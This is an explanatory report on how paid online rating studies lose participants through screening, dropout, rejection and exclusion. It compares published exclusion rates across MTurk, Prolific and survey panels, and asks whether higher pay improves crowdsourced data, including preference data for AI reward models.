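# High exclusion rates in paid online rating studies and their effect on the cost and representativeness of crowdsourced evaluation data

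## How a paid online rating study works and where participants are lost

In a paid online rating study, people registered with a website are paid a small fee to score or compare items such as photographs, advertisements, essays, or two answers that an AI model gave to the same question. Psychologists, market researchers and AI developers all collect data this way, largely because a few hundred people can finish a short study within a day. But a good part of the data never reaches the analysis. Some people turn out not to belong to the group under study, and some leave halfway. Researchers also discard answers from people who seem not to have read the questions or to have let a chatbot answer for them.

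Every paid online rating study has three parties. A researcher writes and funds the task. Crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through an online platform, supply the ratings. The platform lists the task, passes on the pay and records how researchers judged each worker's earlier submissions. Workers often enter their ratings elsewhere, in survey software that the researcher controls. On Connect, CloudResearch's participant panel, researchers who use outside software see the answers but know each worker only by a random ID, while CloudResearch has no access to the answers, according to its *Data Integrity and Security on Connect*. The researcher and the company therefore each judge a worker with only part of the evidence.

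### Marketplaces, panels and exchanges

For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was the best-known source of crowdworkers. It opened in 2005 and at one point had more than 500,000 workers, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). Researchers posted a task at a price, and any worker who passed their filters could take it. The filters were fairly crude and included the worker's country, number of completed tasks and approval rate on past work, according to *Selecting eligible workers*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS. Researchers paid only for work they approved, so a worker whose work was rejected lost the fee and ended up with a lower approval rate. AWS warned its customers that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes as someone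 who relied on the site for full-time work and describes the tasks as typically underpaid. Amazon permanently closed MTurk on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), but much of the published evidence on careless answering still comes from it.

Vetted panels check people before they see a study. Prolific, one of the largest panels used by academics, verifies each participant's identity through an outside service and runs more than 110 checks on the quality of their responses. CloudResearch screens every participant again at each new study, looking at behaviour, the device and signs of AI-written text, according to CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026). In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research*, Christine Cuskley and Justin Sulik compare recruiting by direct appeal to placing a classified ad and hiring whoever answers first,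 and paying extra for a platform that filters people to using a recruiting agency.

Survey exchanges are wholesale markets that connect buyers of survey answers with companies that have access to people. Most exchanges have no workers of their own. Cint, which calls itself the largest exchange, bought its competitor Lucid in 2021 and draws on more than 800 suppliers with over 4,600 panels. Some people on an exchange belong to a panel and expect surveys, while others were playing an online game or reading the news when an offer of a reward appeared. Software then matches each person to a survey. Haskins (2023), in *Evaluating sample suppliers in the digital age*, writes that participants "can come from anywhere and be redirected anywhere", and that buyers know far less about this than suppliers do.

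AI developers use all of these and some sources of their own. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reports that AI labs now tend to use specialist firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts. General panels also seek this work. CloudResearch, for example, says its platform can run tasks in which participants compare two AI answers side by side.

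### From listing to payment

A worker on Prolific sees a listing with a fee and an estimated time. If the researcher screens people inside the study, the listing has a label that says so, according to Prolific's *Can I be screened out of a study?*. The worker reserves a place, follows a link to the survey, consents, and answers a few screening questions. Workers outside the target group leave at this stage with a small fixed fee, for which Prolific's minimum is £0.10 or $0.14. Everyone else reads the instructions, may answer a question to check that they understood them, and starts rating. The items probably include an attention check, a question whose correct answer is obvious to anyone who reads it. At the end, the survey software sends the worker back to Prolific with a completion code, and the submission waits for review.

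The researcher then has 21 days to approve or reject the submission. Prolific prefers that workers be paid within 24 to 48 hours, and if the researcher does nothing, the system approves the submission and pays on day 21. Approval is final. Rejection withholds the fee and counts against the worker, and Prolific removes workers with too many rejections. The researcher can instead ask the worker to "return" the submission, which cancels the fee without the penalty of a rejection.

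The decision about pay often comes before anyone has analysed the data properly, and the researcher cannot take the money back if a problem turns up later.

### Five points of loss

In a hypothetical study, a researcher wants people who use a chatbot at least once a week to compare 20 pairs of AI answers, which takes about twelve minutes. The researcher orders 720 paid submissions on Prolific, and 1,000 people have opened the study by the time it is full.

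Of these, 150 say that they use chatbots less than once a week, and the survey turns them away before the first comparison, which is called a screen-out. Screening can save a researcher from a bad sample. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the cognitive neuroscientist Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues recruited twins online and discovered during screening that most of the pairs were not twins. But a wrong answer at this stage may be honest. Researchers on Prolific can filter people by the profile they filled in when they joined, then ask the same question again in the study. Prolific's *Can I screen participants within my study?* points out that circumstances change, and requires researchers to ask for a return rather than reject someone merely because the two answers differ.

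That leaves 850 people, of whom 100 drop out because they close the window, lose their connection or run past the time limit. Prolific records them as "returned" or "timed out", charges the researcher nothing by default and opens the place to somebody else. Dropouts are easy to overlook because the final file still contains as many people as the researcher requested. The platform's count of dropouts is also imprecise, since "returned" covers people who got bored, people whose browser crashed, and people whom the researcher asked to withdraw because rejecting them would have broken the rules.

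Now 750 people have completed the study. The researcher rejects 30 of them for failing both attention checks. They receive no money, and Prolific automatically offers their places to new participants.

The remaining 720 people receive their pay. The researcher then excludes another 120 from the data: 80 who failed one of the two attention checks, and 40 whose explanations of their choices read like a chatbot's. This exclusion after payment leaves 600 people. The number excluded at this stage depends heavily on the researcher's rule. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* recommends writing the rule before collecting any data, then repeating the analysis with the doubtful cases handled differently to see whether the conclusion changes.

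The last loss is of individual ratings. The 600 people made 12,000 comparisons, and the researcher deletes 600 of these because the click came sooner than anyone could have read two answers, leaving 11,400 usable ratings. Every participant is still in the dataset, so a count of participants doesn't show this loss. Other researchers use agreement as the test. CloudResearch describes a workflow in which several people judge the same item, and the researcher keeps the judgements that agree and sends the disputed items out for another round.

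### Why researchers pay for data they discard

The researcher still paid those 120 people because Prolific treats rejection and exclusion as separate decisions. Rejection happens on the platform and affects a worker's income and record, while exclusion affects only the researcher's analysis. Prolific holds that anyone who completes a study in good faith should be paid, even if the researcher later excludes their data.

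Prolific lets researchers reject participants only on narrow grounds. Its *Who should I reject?* allows rejection for failed attention checks, skipped questions that were both crucial and compulsory, plainly minimal effort, a failed test for AI-written or automated answers, and a completion time more than three standard deviations below the mean. *Why do you need checks in your study?* requires at least two failed attention checks in a study of five minutes or longer, and rules out rejecting people who misunderstood the instructions. Researchers also may not reject someone for rushing a single page or for scoring below some threshold on a measure inside the study. They may exclude people for a low score, but must still pay them. Prolific says that suspicion alone does not justify a rejection.

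Platforms also limit the number of rejections. Prolific sets a limit for each study, and researchers who want to exceed it must send the support team the questions, the offending answers and the participants' IDs (Prolific, *How do I reject or return a submission?*). CloudResearch's Connect caps rejections at 20% of participants (CloudResearch, *Manage Participants*).

Universities add their own requirements. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people, normally reviews how a study pays its participants. CloudResearch notes that some boards require researchers to pay everyone regardless of effort, and it offers a "reject and pay" button for such cases, which records the poor work but still transfers the fee. Other institutions let researchers refuse payment under certain conditions. UC Riverside gives the example of a participant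 who finishes a 30-minute survey in ten minutes or less, but the researcher must have included the rule in both the study protocol and the consent form. Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) describes wrongly withholding pay from a real participant as an ethical harm.

It seems reasonable to require stronger evidence for rejecting participants than for excluding them, because a careful participant who is wrongly rejected loses the fee and possibly access to future work, whereas a wrongful exclusion only loses the study one person's data. When the evidence is strong enough to exclude a participant but not to reject them, the researcher pays them and discards their data.

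On exchanges such as Cint, which bills by the number of completes, buyers do not pay for people who fail their quality checks. According to Cint, these people do not count as completes and do not qualify for an incentive. Buyers can also reject people weeks later. Cint's *Understanding reconciliations* (2025) gives buyers until 25 October to report bad respondents from September, with a reason code for each, and Cint then changes their status from "complete" to "terminated". This billing method gives buyers some reason to be strict. Cint evidently sees the risk, because its *Reconciliation Improvement & Suspension Program (RISP)* describes a monthly review of how many completes its customers reject.

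### One study, several exclusion rates

The researcher in the example could report any of these figures truthfully:

| What the researcher counts as lost | Base | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 rejected | 750 who completed the study | 4% |
| 120 excluded after payment | 720 who received full pay | 17% |
| 150 rejected or excluded after payment | 750 who completed the study | 20% |
| 250 who dropped out or whose data the researcher rejected or excluded | 850 who passed screening | 29% |
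| 400 lost at any point | 1,000 who opened the study | 40% |
| 3,600 ratings from completed submissions | 15,000 ratings | 24% |

Unless another base is stated, "exclusion rate" here means the third of these, the number of people whose data the researcher left out, paid or unpaid, divided by the number who completed the study. It is probably the best single figure for comparing studies. The number of screen-outs depends mostly on how rare the target group is, and dropout depends on factors such as study length and technical faults, so neither is a good measure of carelessness.

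Even the number of people who complete a study depends on how the survey is designed. Prolific lets researchers end the survey immediately for anyone who fails two valid attention checks. If the researcher had done that, the same 30 people would have left early and would not have counted as completing the study. The exclusion rate would have dropped from 20% to 17%, even though the final data would have been the same.

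An exclusion rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the participants may all have given good data or the researchers may not have checked. The psychologist Jaroslav Gottfried reviewed 3,298 articles published in 200 psychology journals in 2022 to see how researchers had checked the quality of online data. In 55% of the studies, they had not checked it at all, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

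### How choices between AI answers become a reward model

When the items are AI answers, a worker reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers often use many thousands of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the workers' choices as well as possible. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The developer then trains a chatbot to produce answers that score highly, using the reward model's scores in place of workers' ratings for a vast number of answers that no person will ever see. A random click counts as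 much as a considered choice in training the reward model, unless the developer finds and removes it.

Exclusions raise the cost of each usable rating, whether the ratings are for a psychology paper or a reward model. The researcher in the example paid 720 people in full but kept the ratings of only 600. Exclusions can also make the ratings less representative. The 600 are not a random sample of the 850 eligible people who started, so if the other 250 would have preferred different answers, the result is skewed towards the preferences of the 600.

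## How many participants are excluded, and why the figures differ so much

The hypothetical researcher above excluded 20% of the people who completed the study. Published exclusion rates range from under 1% to 97%. Some of that spread comes from real differences between platforms, but a good deal of it comes from how strict the researchers were and whom they included in the count.

### The survey that kept 14 people out of 529

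The 97% belongs to Webb and Tangney (2022), who ran a 45-to-50-minute survey on MTurk for a study of suicidal thoughts. They wanted English speakers aged 18 to 24 and took the precautions that guides recommended at the time. They admitted only US workers with approval rates above 95%, paid Amazon extra to filter by age and language, and paid the minimum wage. Within 90 minutes they had 529 respondents, whom they then checked in six steps:

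1. They removed 193 people as ineligible. Of these, 71 were 25 years old, which Amazon's filter allowed, and four did not meet the language requirement. The other 118 gave ages that the filter should have kept out, including 0 and 100.
2. Another 136 twice failed a short true-or-false quiz about the consent form.
3. Sixty did not do the survey: 44 gave up, and 16 clicked straight through to the payment code.
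4. Sixteen failed at least one of three attention checks.
5. Forty-seven finished in under 20 minutes.
6. Sixty-three gave odd answers when asked for ten sentences about who they were and ten about who they would be.

That left 14 people, or 2.6%, and many readers judged MTurk as a whole by this result. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers, Not Recruitment Platforms*, reply that most of the 529 never took part. Steps 1 and 2 screened out 329 people before the survey began, and 44 more abandoned it. They also consider some of the failures normal. In laboratory studies, about 25% to 45% of people misunderstand parts of a consent form, and 14% to 18% of motivated participants fail this kind of attention check, compared with about 10% here. They attribute much of the rest to the survey's design. They estimate that it paid about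 $6 for up to 50 minutes, when online surveys should ideally take 5 to 15. It also asked for at least 20 sentences of writing without explaining why.

The criticism of the base is correct, but leaving out the people who never took part barely changes the exclusion rate. Webb and Tangney excluded 142 of the 156 respondents (91%) who reached the end of the survey, counting the 16 who clicked through.

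The choice of rule matters far more. Cuskley and Sulik exclude people only for failing more than one attention check. Three people did that, so with the 16 who clicked through, the exclusion rate would have been 12%. Excluding everyone who failed a single check raises it to 21%, and adding the 20-minute limit raises it to 51%. The remaining 40 points come from one researcher, Webb, reading the free-text answers and judging which ones looked wrong.

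That reading is open to dispute. Cuskley and Sulik point out that many people in their early twenties expect to get married or buy a car, so repeated answers of this kind prove little. But several respondents listed the same phrases in the same order, which is unlikely if they answered honestly and separately. The speed limit is probably the weaker rule, since practised survey takers can be quick without being careless. The 2.6% therefore does not show how many MTurk workers were real people, and Webb and Tangney did not offer it as an estimate for the whole site. Their survey does show that some workers copied answers and that a paid age filter let through well over a hundred people it should have excluded.

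### Mechanical Turk with a shorter task and better pay

Most of Cuskley and Sulik's objections do not apply to *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn, 2024), which used MTurk to test a screen on which people choose which of their health data to share. The task took about 15 minutes and paid $3, or $12 an hour, the minimum Cuskley and Sulik set for their own studies. Workers needed 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. The exclusion rule was fairly lenient, removing only people who failed at least two of three attention checks.

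Leimstädtner and colleagues report excluding 414 of 621 complete submissions, or 67%. They also report rejecting 60.47% of all MTurk submissions, after reviewing each one by hand and finding at least two faults, such as a failed check or an irrelevant comment. Excluding 414 submissions would leave 207 people, but they analysed 227, which would mean an exclusion rate of 63%. Both rates are at least double the 15% to 30% they had expected from older guidance. They suspected automatic form-filling and text-generation tools but did not test for them.

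This experiment ended before April 2023. Cuskley and Sulik would probably answer that MTurk's own filters were never enough and that researchers should have paid for a vetting service. They accept that data quality on unfiltered MTurk was poor, and cite an estimate that about 40% of its workers provided unacceptable responses.

### The same survey on different platforms

If one study uses MTurk and another uses Prolific, a difference in their exclusion rates could come from the platform or the survey. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, gave the same survey to people from several sources. In September 2020 they requested 500 Americans from each source and set no quality filters. On Prolific, 69% passed both attention checks, compared with 46% on MTurk and about 22% on panels run by Qualtrics and Dynata, two companies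 that find respondents for researchers.

Peer and colleagues were measuring attention and did not exclude participants who failed their checks. Excluding them would have removed 31% of participants on Prolific, 55% on MTurk and 78% on the two panels. These rates are high partly because the checks were demanding. One check included a statement that the participant was not paying attention to the questions, and only "strongly disagree" counted as a pass.

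Participants who failed the checks also answered less consistently on MTurk than on Prolific. The survey contained 18 statements about how much people enjoy thinking, some worded in the opposite direction. Peer and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when a group's answers to related questions are consistent and close to 0 when they are not. On MTurk, alpha was 0.94 among people who passed both checks and −0.12 among those who failed. On Prolific, the figures were 0.92 and 0.86 respectively. Many of the Prolific participants who failed had apparently read the statements properly, so excluding them all would have discarded a lot of good data.

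In March 2021 Peer and colleagues ran a similar survey with reputation filters, requiring an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 earlier submissions. This time they compared MTurk, Prolific and a CloudResearch service that drew on MTurk's workers but blocked those it judged low quality. CloudResearch's participants passed both checks most often, followed by Prolific's and then MTurk's. On an overall quality score from 0 to 7, Prolific averaged 5.87, CloudResearch 5.78 and MTurk 4.55. The CloudResearch and MTurk samples came from the same pool and had the same reputation filters, so CloudResearch's vetting most likely explains the gap between them. Filtering by approval rate could do little to improve quality, because half of the MTurk workers in the 2020 survey already reported a rate of 98% or higher.

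Three of the five authors worked for Prolific. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021), a response to an early version of the paper, pointed this out and disputed the suggestion that money spent on other platforms was wasted. But OConnell, Bautista and colleagues point out in *Caution when Crowdsourcing* that CloudResearch sponsored that reply. They set out to make an independent comparison, using data from April 2022, and published it in a student journal in 2025.

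O'Connell and colleagues posted the same 15-minute survey on MTurk and Prolific, paid $2 for it and set no quality filters. Participants aged 18 to 25 tried out a fictitious dating app, rated profiles and judged whether people in pictures were high or low in weight. They kept 35 of 354 MTurk participants (9.89%) and 153 of 345 Prolific participants (44.35%, misprinted as 43.34% in the abstract).

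MTurk's age filter failed again. OConnell and colleagues had paid Amazon an extra 50 cents per person to use it, yet 125 MTurk participants gave an age outside the range, compared with none on Prolific.

Almost all the losses on Prolific came from two strict rules. The researchers removed 113 people for wrong or illogical answers to two open questions, one of which asked what the survey was for. Some answers were plainly worthless, such as a description of the sea. They removed another 76 for judging a picture differently the second time it appeared, although a person can honestly change their mind about a borderline case. The 56% exclusion rate on Prolific therefore reflects the rules as much as the participants. The gap between the platforms is better evidence about the participants, because the same rules applied to both. Among participants who got as far as the open questions, those questions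 eliminated 65% on MTurk and 33% on Prolific.

### Rating studies from 2026

Recent studies on Prolific have mostly excluded far fewer people. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans to rate how likely everyday events were, such as someone being sincere when they thank their boss. Participants needed an approval rate of at least 98%, and each answered six attention checks scattered among the ratings. Of the 341 people who completed the first experiment, nine (2.6%) failed the checks.

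Studies in which people judge AI systems or their output have similar figures. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), in which participants evaluated answers from language models, excluded four people for poor responses and analysed 200. The researchers had also planned to exclude anyone who finished in under four minutes, but nobody did. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used fact-checkers from Prolific's "AI taskers", a group the platform qualifies in advance for work on AI models. They worked for 53 minutes on average at £15 an hour, and only four of 424 failed the attention checks. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), people judged test items written by humans and by AI. Although the researchers accepted only workers with a perfect approval record, they excluded nine of 115 for failing at least half of eight checks. *Antisocial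 behavior towards large language model users* (2026), an experiment with a representative UK sample, lost ten of 501 participants.

Two other studies have higher totals, but carelessness accounts for only part of them. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) examined how errors in automatic subtitles affect opinions of a speaker. The researchers excluded 43 of 250 people: 19 who failed attention checks, seven who ran into a software bug, and 17 who correctly guessed the purpose of the experiment. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants used an AI assistant that replied after a set delay. The researchers excluded 69 of 309 people (22%). Only one had failed the attention check and two had rushed. Most of the others were excluded because the assistant had replied more slowly than the experiment required.

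The table gives exclusion rates for the studies described so far. Each rate is a share of the people who completed the study or, in some of the 2026 studies, of the people recruited. The figures for Peer and colleagues show how many people would have been excluded for failing either check.

| Study | Platform, year and pay | Reason for exclusion | Excluded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current** | | | | |
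| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Prolific "AI taskers", 2026, £15 an hour | Failed attention checks | 4 of 424 | 1% |
| *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* | Prolific, 2026 | Failed both checks, or demographic data missing | 10 of 501 | 2% |
| *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* | Prolific, 2026 | Failed a response-quality check | 4 of 204 | 2% |
| Chi and colleagues, first experiment | Prolific, 2026, at least $12.50 an hour | Failed attention checks | 9 of 341 | 3% |
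| *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* | Prolific, 2026 | Failed at least four of eight checks | 9 of 115 | 8% |
| *Lost in Transcription* | Prolific, 2026 | Failed checks, guessed the purpose, or met a bug | 43 of 250 | 17% |
| *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* | Prolific, 2026, $4 for 25 minutes | Mostly technical delays | 69 of 309 | 22% |
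| **History (data from before 2025)** | | | | |
| Peer and colleagues | Prolific, 2020, £1.50 for 13 minutes | Failed either of two checks | 156 of 499 | 31% |
| Peer and colleagues | MTurk, 2020, $1.50 for 13 minutes | Failed either of two checks | 254 of 465 | 55% |
| OConnell and colleagues | Prolific, 2022, $8 an hour | Several rules, including free text and repeated pictures | 192 of 345 | 56% |
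| Leimstädtner and colleagues | MTurk, before April 2023, $12 an hour | Failed at least two of three checks | 414 of 621 | 67% |
| Peer and colleagues | Qualtrics and Dynata panels, 2020 | Failed either of two checks | 788 of 1,014 | 78% |
| OConnell and colleagues | MTurk, 2022, $8 an hour | The same rules as on Prolific, plus age | 319 of 354 | 90% |
| Webb and Tangney | MTurk, published 2022, minimum wage | Clicking through, failed checks, speed, free text | 142 of 156 | 91% |

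### Where the spread comes from

The platform clearly matters, because identical surveys produced much worse results on MTurk than on Prolific in both 2020 and 2022, even though the two teams used different checks.

The strictness of the exclusion rule can matter just as much, and its effect is easy to isolate because researchers can apply several rules to the same people. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how congresswomen come across on screen, applied several rules to 3,845 completed responses. The most lenient rule removed nobody, excluding everyone who failed an attention check removed 6.3%, and also excluding seven people who had needed a second try at a sound test raised that to 6.5%. The difference can be much larger in a poorer sample. The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that one sample lost 18%, nearly half or 64% of its members, depending on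 the rule.

Some exclusion rules are so lenient that they remove almost nobody. The first study in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) excluded participants only if they failed an attention check and also got all three memory questions wrong, and none of the 481 did. Five further studies used a stricter rule and together still excluded only ten of 1,083 people. At the other extreme, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), in which people rated an AI system's answers and refusals, removed anyone who failed either of two checks.

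A reported exclusion rate can omit people who were screened out before the count began. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, excluded 71 of 1,829 people recruited from six platforms in 2021, or 4%. But the survey began with three simple tests, such as picking out a picture of a cat, and the researchers kept no data from anyone who failed them. The 1,829 therefore includes only people who passed, and the number who failed is unknown. The final sample of 165 in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), recruited through CloudResearch's Connect, likewise leaves out everyone the survey automatically turned away for failing an attention or bot check.

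Chi and colleagues' second experiment shows how large this effect can be. They began with an 18-question test of whether people could grasp what a speaker implies. Of the 1,196 people whose tests they approved, 676 passed and were invited to the main experiment. Of the 594 who finished it, 54 (9%) failed the attention checks. Only 540 of the original 1,196 people reached the final data, a loss of 55%. Some of the missing people had passed the test but never took or finished the main experiment. The 9% rate is a better measure of carelessness, while the 55% loss is closer to what the researchers had to pay for.

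The effect of task length is harder to establish. Cuskley and Sulik cite evidence that people speed up and become more careless towards the end of long questionnaires, which seems plausible for Webb and Tangney's survey. But the fact-checkers on Prolific worked even longer and almost all passed. They were experienced in this kind of work and earned well over twice as much per hour, so length could still matter for less experienced or worse-paid workers. None of these studies tested the effect of length directly by giving similar people a short and a long version of the same task.

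### Which figures to use today

On a vetted panel, researchers can reasonably expect between 1% and 10% of the people who complete a study to fail simple checks. Every 2026 Prolific study described here falls in that range, not counting exclusions for technical problems or for correctly guessing the study's purpose. Cuskley and Sulik similarly suggest running a small pilot and aiming for about 7% to 10% unusable participants before recruiting everyone else. For exclusions of all kinds, researchers should allow for 20% or a little more. Ali and colleagues, for example, removed a quarter of their sample in a study of AI answers.

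These ranges are rough because they come from a handful of studies, nearly all from one platform and several limited to workers with excellent records. Researchers with very bad data may also have been less likely to publish. The ranges apply to studies that use ordinary attention checks. Studies that check every free-text answer for signs of AI, or require identical ratings when an item is repeated, will probably exclude more participants.

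No such range of exclusion rates exists for open marketplaces today. For MTurk, about 40% to 67% is a fair summary of the period from 2020 to early 2023 if the researcher used attention checks or a general measure of quality. Rates of around 90% required several strict rules combined. MTurk has since closed, so these figures are only historical. The 78% for the Qualtrics and Dynata panels is also too old, and depends too much on two demanding checks, to serve as a current estimate for panels and exchanges still in business. Anyone buying participants from an open marketplace now would do better to run a pilot with their own exclusion rule than to rely on a published rate.

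## Why generous pay does not prevent exclusions

Raising pay gets more people to take a study and finish it, but it has a much weaker effect on how carefully they answer. This is mainly because a careless submission earns the same fee as a careful one unless somebody catches it.

### What a careless worker can earn

Suppose a study pays $5 and takes 20 minutes to do carefully. A careful worker completes three such studies an hour and earns $15. A careless worker who clicks through each one in five minutes completes twelve an hour and, with 95% of them approved, earns $57. If every study paid $10, the careful worker would earn $30 an hour and the careless one $114, so the gap would double from $42 to $84.

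The size of the fee does not affect whether careful rating or clicking through earns more per hour. Clicking through takes a quarter of the time, so it pays better whenever researchers approve more than a quarter of the submissions produced that way.

The $57 figure assumes that another study is always available, which is often untrue. A worker who can find only one $5 study earns $5 by answering carefully and $4.75 on average by clicking through. Answering carefully takes 15 minutes longer and earns 25 cents more, or $1 an hour. Doubling the fee raises this to $2 an hour, which is still a weak incentive to read the questions. If researchers approved only half of all careless submissions, the same 15 minutes would be worth $10 an hour at the old fee and $20 at the new one. Higher pay therefore does little to encourage care unless the checks catch careless submissions.

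Most people on vetted panels evidently resist the temptation, since at least 90% of them pass simple checks. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (Fowler, Jiao and Pitts, 2022) cites interviews with 100 heavy users of MTurk, many of whom took pride in their work and did not want to game the system.

### When a good record is worth protecting

The usual argument for paying well is that it gives workers more to lose if they are caught being careless. Enough rejections end a worker's access to the platform, and that access is worth more when the platform pays better. Economists make the same argument about ordinary jobs and call pay set above the going rate for this reason an efficiency wage.

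This works if rejection is likely and costly. The careless worker in the example has 0.6 submissions rejected per hour. Each rejection would have to cost that worker $70 in future earnings, or 14 times the fee, for clicking through to earn no more than careful work. If researchers rejected half of the careless submissions, $2.50 per rejection would be enough.

A rejection puts a worker's future earnings at risk, and those depend mainly on what other researchers' studies pay. A researcher who doubles the fee for a single study therefore doubles what a careless worker can make from it but barely changes the future earnings at risk. A platform can do more to increase them by raising pay across all its studies, especially if its workers have few other ways to earn as much.

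The bigger weakness is that careless work is unlikely to be rejected. It is hard to prove that someone's opinion is careless, and Prolific allows rejection only on narrow grounds. Researchers also appear to approve nearly all submissions that workers complete with the help of AI. Ahler and colleagues, cited by Fowler and colleagues, warn that approval rates make workers look better than they are because researchers who use MTurk only occasionally gain little from checking work closely. Needing the money does not guarantee care either. Peer and colleagues found the worst data on MTurk among people who called the site their main source of income but spent only a few hours a week on it.

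### What higher pay does change

The clearest benefit of higher pay is that fewer people drop out. In *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) recruited 225 people on Prolific to play two ten-minute learning games and then answer a 66-question survey. They randomly assigned people to advertised pay of either $7.25 an hour (the US minimum wage) or $14.50. About half of the people at each rate read longer instructions, which warned that some participants found the games boring and explained that dropouts damage the data, and had to type a promise to finish. Participants received no money until they had completed both parts.

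At the lower pay rate, 44% of people given the short instructions dropped out, compared with 36% of those given the longer ones. At the higher rate, about 23% of both groups dropped out. With the short instructions, doubling the pay multiplied the odds of finishing by about 2.5, although the groups were small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.8. The longer instructions had no statistically significant effect. Similar instructions had cut dropout from about 50% to 20% in an earlier five-minute survey on MTurk, so they may help mainly when a task is short or badly paid.

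Crump and colleagues (2013) had already seen the same pattern on MTurk. About 25% of people dropped out of a learning task when it paid $0.75, but only 11% did when they could earn up to $4.50. The better-paid version also filled faster, with 40 people in two hours compared with roughly two days for the lower-paid one.

Lower dropout saves time and makes the groups in an experiment easier to compare, but it does not necessarily reduce exclusions. A bored participant who would have quit may instead stay for the money, click through the rest, and end up excluded. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

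Fairness is a reason to pay well whether or not higher pay improves the data. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) cites a median wage on MTurk of $1.77 an hour. A researcher who pays several times that amount is treating workers better.

### Whether people answer more carefully for more money

Most experiments on MTurk have found that higher pay has little or no effect. Crump and colleagues asked people to work out the rule that sorted a set of shapes into two categories, and the better-paid group made about as many errors as the others. *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* (Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues, 2025) found no effect of financial rewards on discovering the rule in five experiments with similar tasks, but a different result in a sixth, where people had to recognise categories. Discovering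 a rule takes some insight as well as effort, so these experiments are an imperfect guide to rating studies, where most people could do the task properly if they tried.

The evidence on questionnaires is more relevant but less consistent. *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) compared MTurk workers in the United States and India. Litman reports in *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk* that pay did not affect how consistently people in either country answered related questions. But Ritchey and colleagues cite two experiments in which raising pay to $10 an hour, from $4 in one and 20 cents in the other, improved data from workers in India but not in the United States. The studies may disagree because they measured quality differently. In any case, a benefit from raising pay from 20 cents an hour is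 little evidence of what would happen if a researcher raised it from $15 to $30.

Ritchey and colleagues also found that people with higher actual hourly pay scored slightly better in the learning games, with a correlation of 0.16. They took this as a sign that pay could improve data from Americans too. The evidence is weak because a person's actual hourly pay also depended on how fast they worked, and far more of the low-paid people had dropped out.

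*Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* (Andersen and Lau, 2018) tested whether pay affected performance in a task that could last an hour. For at least $2, 364 MTurk workers read about candidates in a simulated election and then voted. In the first half of the simulation, slightly under 90% of the lowest-paid group passed the later attention checks, compared with everyone in the better-paid groups. The difference was not statistically significant and did not recur in the second half, when Andersen and Lau had expected tired, badly paid people to do worst. Pay also had no consistent effect on how long people spent or how much they read.

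Robertson and Yoon (2019), in *You Get What You Pay For*, provide the best evidence that higher pay does improve accuracy. They gave ten questions to 1,000 MTurk workers, split into four groups of 250 that were paid different amounts. Four questions needed some maths, and six needed careful reading. The lowest-paid group averaged 5.2 correct answers. The table shows how many more the other groups got right, after adjusting for age, gender, education and income.

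| Pay for a task of about ten minutes | Extra correct maths answers (out of 4) | Extra correct reading answers (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | – | – |
| $0.25, plus $0.10 per correct answer | 0.39 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| $1.50 | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.59 |
| $1.25, plus $0.10 per correct answer | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Tripling the flat fee from $0.50 to $1.50, or from $3 to $9 an hour, raised scores on the reading questions by about ten percentage points, but even the best-paid group got nearly four questions in ten wrong. The higher fee may have raised scores by attracting different people, because Robertson and Yoon posted each version as a separate listing on a different day, and workers saw the pay before they accepted. Workers paid $1.50 also spent no longer on the questions than those paid $0.50, which suggests that the higher fee attracted better readers more than it made anyone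 slow down.

### Bonuses, encouragement and penalties

Bonuses change the incentive more directly than a higher flat fee, because a careless worker doesn't earn them. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, by Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, reports randomised experiments on MTurk in which bonuses for high-quality work improved quality on some tasks. But paying for quality requires a way to measure it, and unlike a maths question, a question about which of two chatbot replies a person prefers often has no correct answer. Researchers can pay a bonus for passing attention checks, but this mainly rewards people for spotting the checks.

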